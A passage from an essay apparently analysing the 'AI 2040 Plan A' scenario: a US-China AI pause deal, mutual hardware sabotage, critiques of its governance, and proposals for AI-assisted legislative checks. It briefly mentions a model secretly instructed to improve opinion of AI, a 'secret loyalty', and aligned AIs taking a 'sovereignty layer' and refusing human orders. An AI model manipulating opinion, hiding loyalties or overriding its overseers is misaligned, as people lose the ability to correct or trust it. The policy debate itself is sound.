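3. Training resumes under a limit on ability, which both countries raise together. Companies must publish how they build, train and align their models. They keep the weights secret, because anyone who had them could easily remove a model's safeguards.
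4. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
5. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AIs roughly as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
6. In 2040, once people are confident that they have solved alignment, they allow superintelligence.

Each country continues to regulate its own companies, so there is no global regulator for anyone to capture. Publication should expose the kind of secret instruction that made Safer-4 improve people's opinion of AI. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a shorter version of the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares publication to the list of ingredients on food. A customer who disliked one company's ingredients could buy from another.

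Computing hardware also spreads. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, America has about 80% of it before the deal, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%. By 2040 those shares become 35%, 20% and 45%.

The plan does less for ordinary people's bargaining power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the others live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. But a government pays this dividend and could in principle stop.

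The deal also needs some protection in case a country breaks it, so America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada. Each country's chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the hardware they have built since it began.

This resembles the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the bid. Plan A goes further, because each country deliberately puts its hardware where its rival can destroy it.

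### Who governs in 2040

Scott Alexander wrote some of Plan A but isn't listed as an author. Speaking only for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he divides government at the end of the story into two layers. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. Aligned AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes the nuclear weapons. If someone attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason, the AIs refuse.

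This differs from both outcomes in Appendix V, because no human group ends up with hard power. It would also resolve Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button", but by removing human control. The AIs may not share one set of values. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and he expects the AIs to settle conflicts by bargaining.

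The AIs would still have to tell a coup from a lawful emergency. That is a constitutional court's job, but the AIs would also command the weapons. An AI that stops every attempt to overthrow a government would protect the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people as well as from its own generals. Alexander doesn't explain whether or how humans could take back the sovereignty layer. He justifies the handover by arguing that the remaining dangers in 2040 come from humans, who could start a war or break a deal. If he is right, people would be accepting a limit on their own power in exchange for safety from one another, and they should at least get to vote on it first.

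Once superintelligence exists, it would help human governments plan humanity's future in space. The epilogue even discusses what kind of auction should be used to allocate galaxies. This proposal is public, unlike the secret division of space in *AI 2027*, so people can object to it fourteen years in advance.

### If there is no deal

AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives. The letters A to D come from a scheme Greenblatt published in 2025, and the first four rows below follow his version. Plan S, for shutdown, was added later.

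| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | America and China, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The American government, which secures a lead for its own companies | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | Ten to thirty worried employees of a company that keeps racing | Very little |
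| S | Governments, which stop the development of more capable AI | As long as the ban lasts |

Alexander (2026) sorts these plans into two groups in *Against SURA*. Plans A and S need a global pause, while B, C and to some extent D are for a world in which the race continues. He thinks people who want a pause should also prepare for the second group, because they may not get a pause.

Any plan in the second group could still leave very few people in control if alignment succeeded. AI Futures Project expects the leaders of the winning project to have the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer these leaders options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

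### Who settles an argument?

The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's hardware, but hardly explains how they would agree on what to forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards an AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones are alarmed. The President phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts it too. More generally, countries ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by "bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

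One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers a race. But although Plan A spreads AI among dozens of companies, it leaves the largest decisions mostly to two leaders, only one of whom faces elections.

The voting rules of the satellite consortium Intelsat suggest a better procedure. When America and its partners founded it in 1964, the American company held 61% of the votes, but major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so America could block any of them but couldn't impose one by itself. China would never accept a 61% American share, but a similar rule with two large members might require the support of several smaller countries for each important decision, which would give those countries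 a say that doesn't depend on their ability to make threats.

The same post also raises a concern about surveillance, because governments could physically read almost everything that passes through the monitored data centres, and nearly all the economy's work would happen there. The plan sets aside capacity for customers whose conversations nobody stores. However, the post's limits allow 100,000 of today's advanced chips, or their equivalent, for full privacy and 100 million for partial privacy, compared with 100 billion for none. Only about 0.1% of the total would have any privacy protection. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and argued that surveillance would be worse in a race with fewer companies and more secrecy.

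### Would anyone agree to it?

The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. The leading AI companies would probably fight it. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the team as expecting the companies to find reasons why the deal is bad for America and humanity.

An American president would have to give up a lead. China might not think it needs a deal, since it already leads in batteries, robots and electricity and may expect to catch up in AI. The plan acknowledges that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but it would also strengthen America's. Friedman adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put things, though they are sovereign countries.

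Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* that many agreements look impossible until a crisis makes them happen. Few people in January 2020 expected governments to hand out trillions in cash that year. Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when America and the Soviet Union planned the war together while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. He also thinks American politicians have a motive they lacked with nuclear weapons, because a president could use a superintelligence, but not a nuclear arsenal, to become dictator of the United States.

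A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement raised a harder problem. If both presidential candidates in 2028 compete to sound tough on AI, the simplest promise is to take over the AI companies, which the law may already allow. A takeover wouldn't need China's consent, and it would increase the president's power, whereas Plan A reduces it. Aschenbrenner predicted something similar. The appeal of a takeover makes Plan A less likely even if officials become as frightened as AI Futures Project hopes.

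### Dry tinder

Davidson accepts the plan's basic logic but worries about what happens if the deal breaks down. The deal holds back software while companies keep building data centres, so if it collapsed, the race that followed could be much faster.

By his figures, the world has 100 times as much computing hardware in 2033 as when the deal began, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would be 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and 625 times faster (5⁴) in 2040. At the 2040 speed, a process that would have taken a year would take about 14 hours.

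Mutual destruction of hardware is supposed to prevent this, but it would have to happen within hours or days. Davidson's main doubt is whether leaders would go through with it. If America cheated, China could either join the race or trigger the destruction, which would also destroy its own data centres and most of its robots and factories. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which requires a country only to refrain from attacking, this arrangement would require it to wreck its own economy because of an inspector's report. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for days about whether an AI project was dangerous. A government might also use the threat for other purposes or, as Friedman warns, strike first because of a false alarm.

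If the deal ended, the destruction would also undo much of the plan's spread of power. Countries keep some of their older chips in storage, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal. China's computing power would therefore fall from about half of America's to a tenth, though China would keep the published research.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs might eventually carry out the destruction without asking humans. That would make the threat believable, but it would also create an AI with a standing order to use force, much like Consensus-1. His more attractive suggestion is to limit new hardware first and let software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, countries could still build more data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. But software leaks to secret projects more easily, and AIs that are more capable for their size may be harder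 to understand.

### Faster, slower or never

Some critics object to the delay itself. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die between 2030 and 2040. If superintelligence could have saved a tenth of them, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or fewer if Plan A's expert-level AIs found cures in the meantime. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so on these invented figures the delay is worth it for anyone who thinks it lowers the risk by at least that much. Kokotajlo thinks it lowers the risk by far more. He believes AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

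Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. If it is coming soon, the "slowdown" would still bring the fastest growth in history, around 85% a year by 2032–33.

Others would prefer a much longer pause, as in Plan S. Alexander gives several reasons against it. Arms-control treaties tend to decay, and New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A project using hidden chips might succeed after more than a decade. Ordinary hardware would also keep improving until too many people could train a dangerous AI for anyone to monitor them all. These are good reasons to expect a pause to end, but they also apply to Plan A. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, someone who seems to belong to the team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade before 2040. With the extra hardware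 that Davidson describes, a collapse in 2039 could be worse than one in a world that had built none.

AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a version of Plan S in which the world stops for several years and then resumes with a better plan. The choice between the two depends mainly on whether more capable AIs would help with alignment before the deal failed.

One reader thought only Plan S could avoid concentrated power. He argued that for every plan that shares power, there is a nearly identical one that leaves power with the governments in charge, and that they would choose that one. For instance, they could keep Plan A's inspections and drop its privacy rules. This is the best objection to Plan A as a way of spreading control, though it also counts against Plan S, because a government that enforced a shutdown could keep some chips for itself. Either plan would need someone outside the executive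 who could notice and object.

### AI for legislatures and courts

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, asks how to upgrade democracy so that people keep their freedom. Like Amodei, Fisher worries that governments will no longer depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Fisher counts this dependence among the "implicit guardrails" that AI removes, and thinks democracies need explicit ones that work as fast as the executive does. Fisher proposes using AI to help legislatures and courts check the executive, through "superchecks and superbalances".

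This approach accepts a highly automated government, whereas Plan A tries to keep any one government or company from getting far ahead. It could also work without China's agreement. If Congress had its own AI and a right to see the Oversight Committee's logs, the AI could read every conversation overnight and give members a list of suspicious orders. A court could hear an urgent case within hours, with AI doing the research and a judge deciding. This speed would make the Vice President's claim that Congress is too slow much less convincing.

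The AI that serves Congress would need to come from a different supplier than the executive's AI, or at least have independent auditors. Otherwise a secret loyalty like the one in Kastner's story could affect both at once. Members of Congress could also come to defer to their AI, so that one AI would be checking another while humans signed the findings, though that would still be better than one AI with no check.

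A check on the committee also has to be enforceable. A court can rule that the committee has broken the law, but the committee commands the AIs that would carry out the ruling. The military's AIs would have to be trained in advance to obey a valid court order over the committee's orders. Congress could require this fairly easily while the armed forces are still mostly human, and could make it a condition of every contract for military AI.
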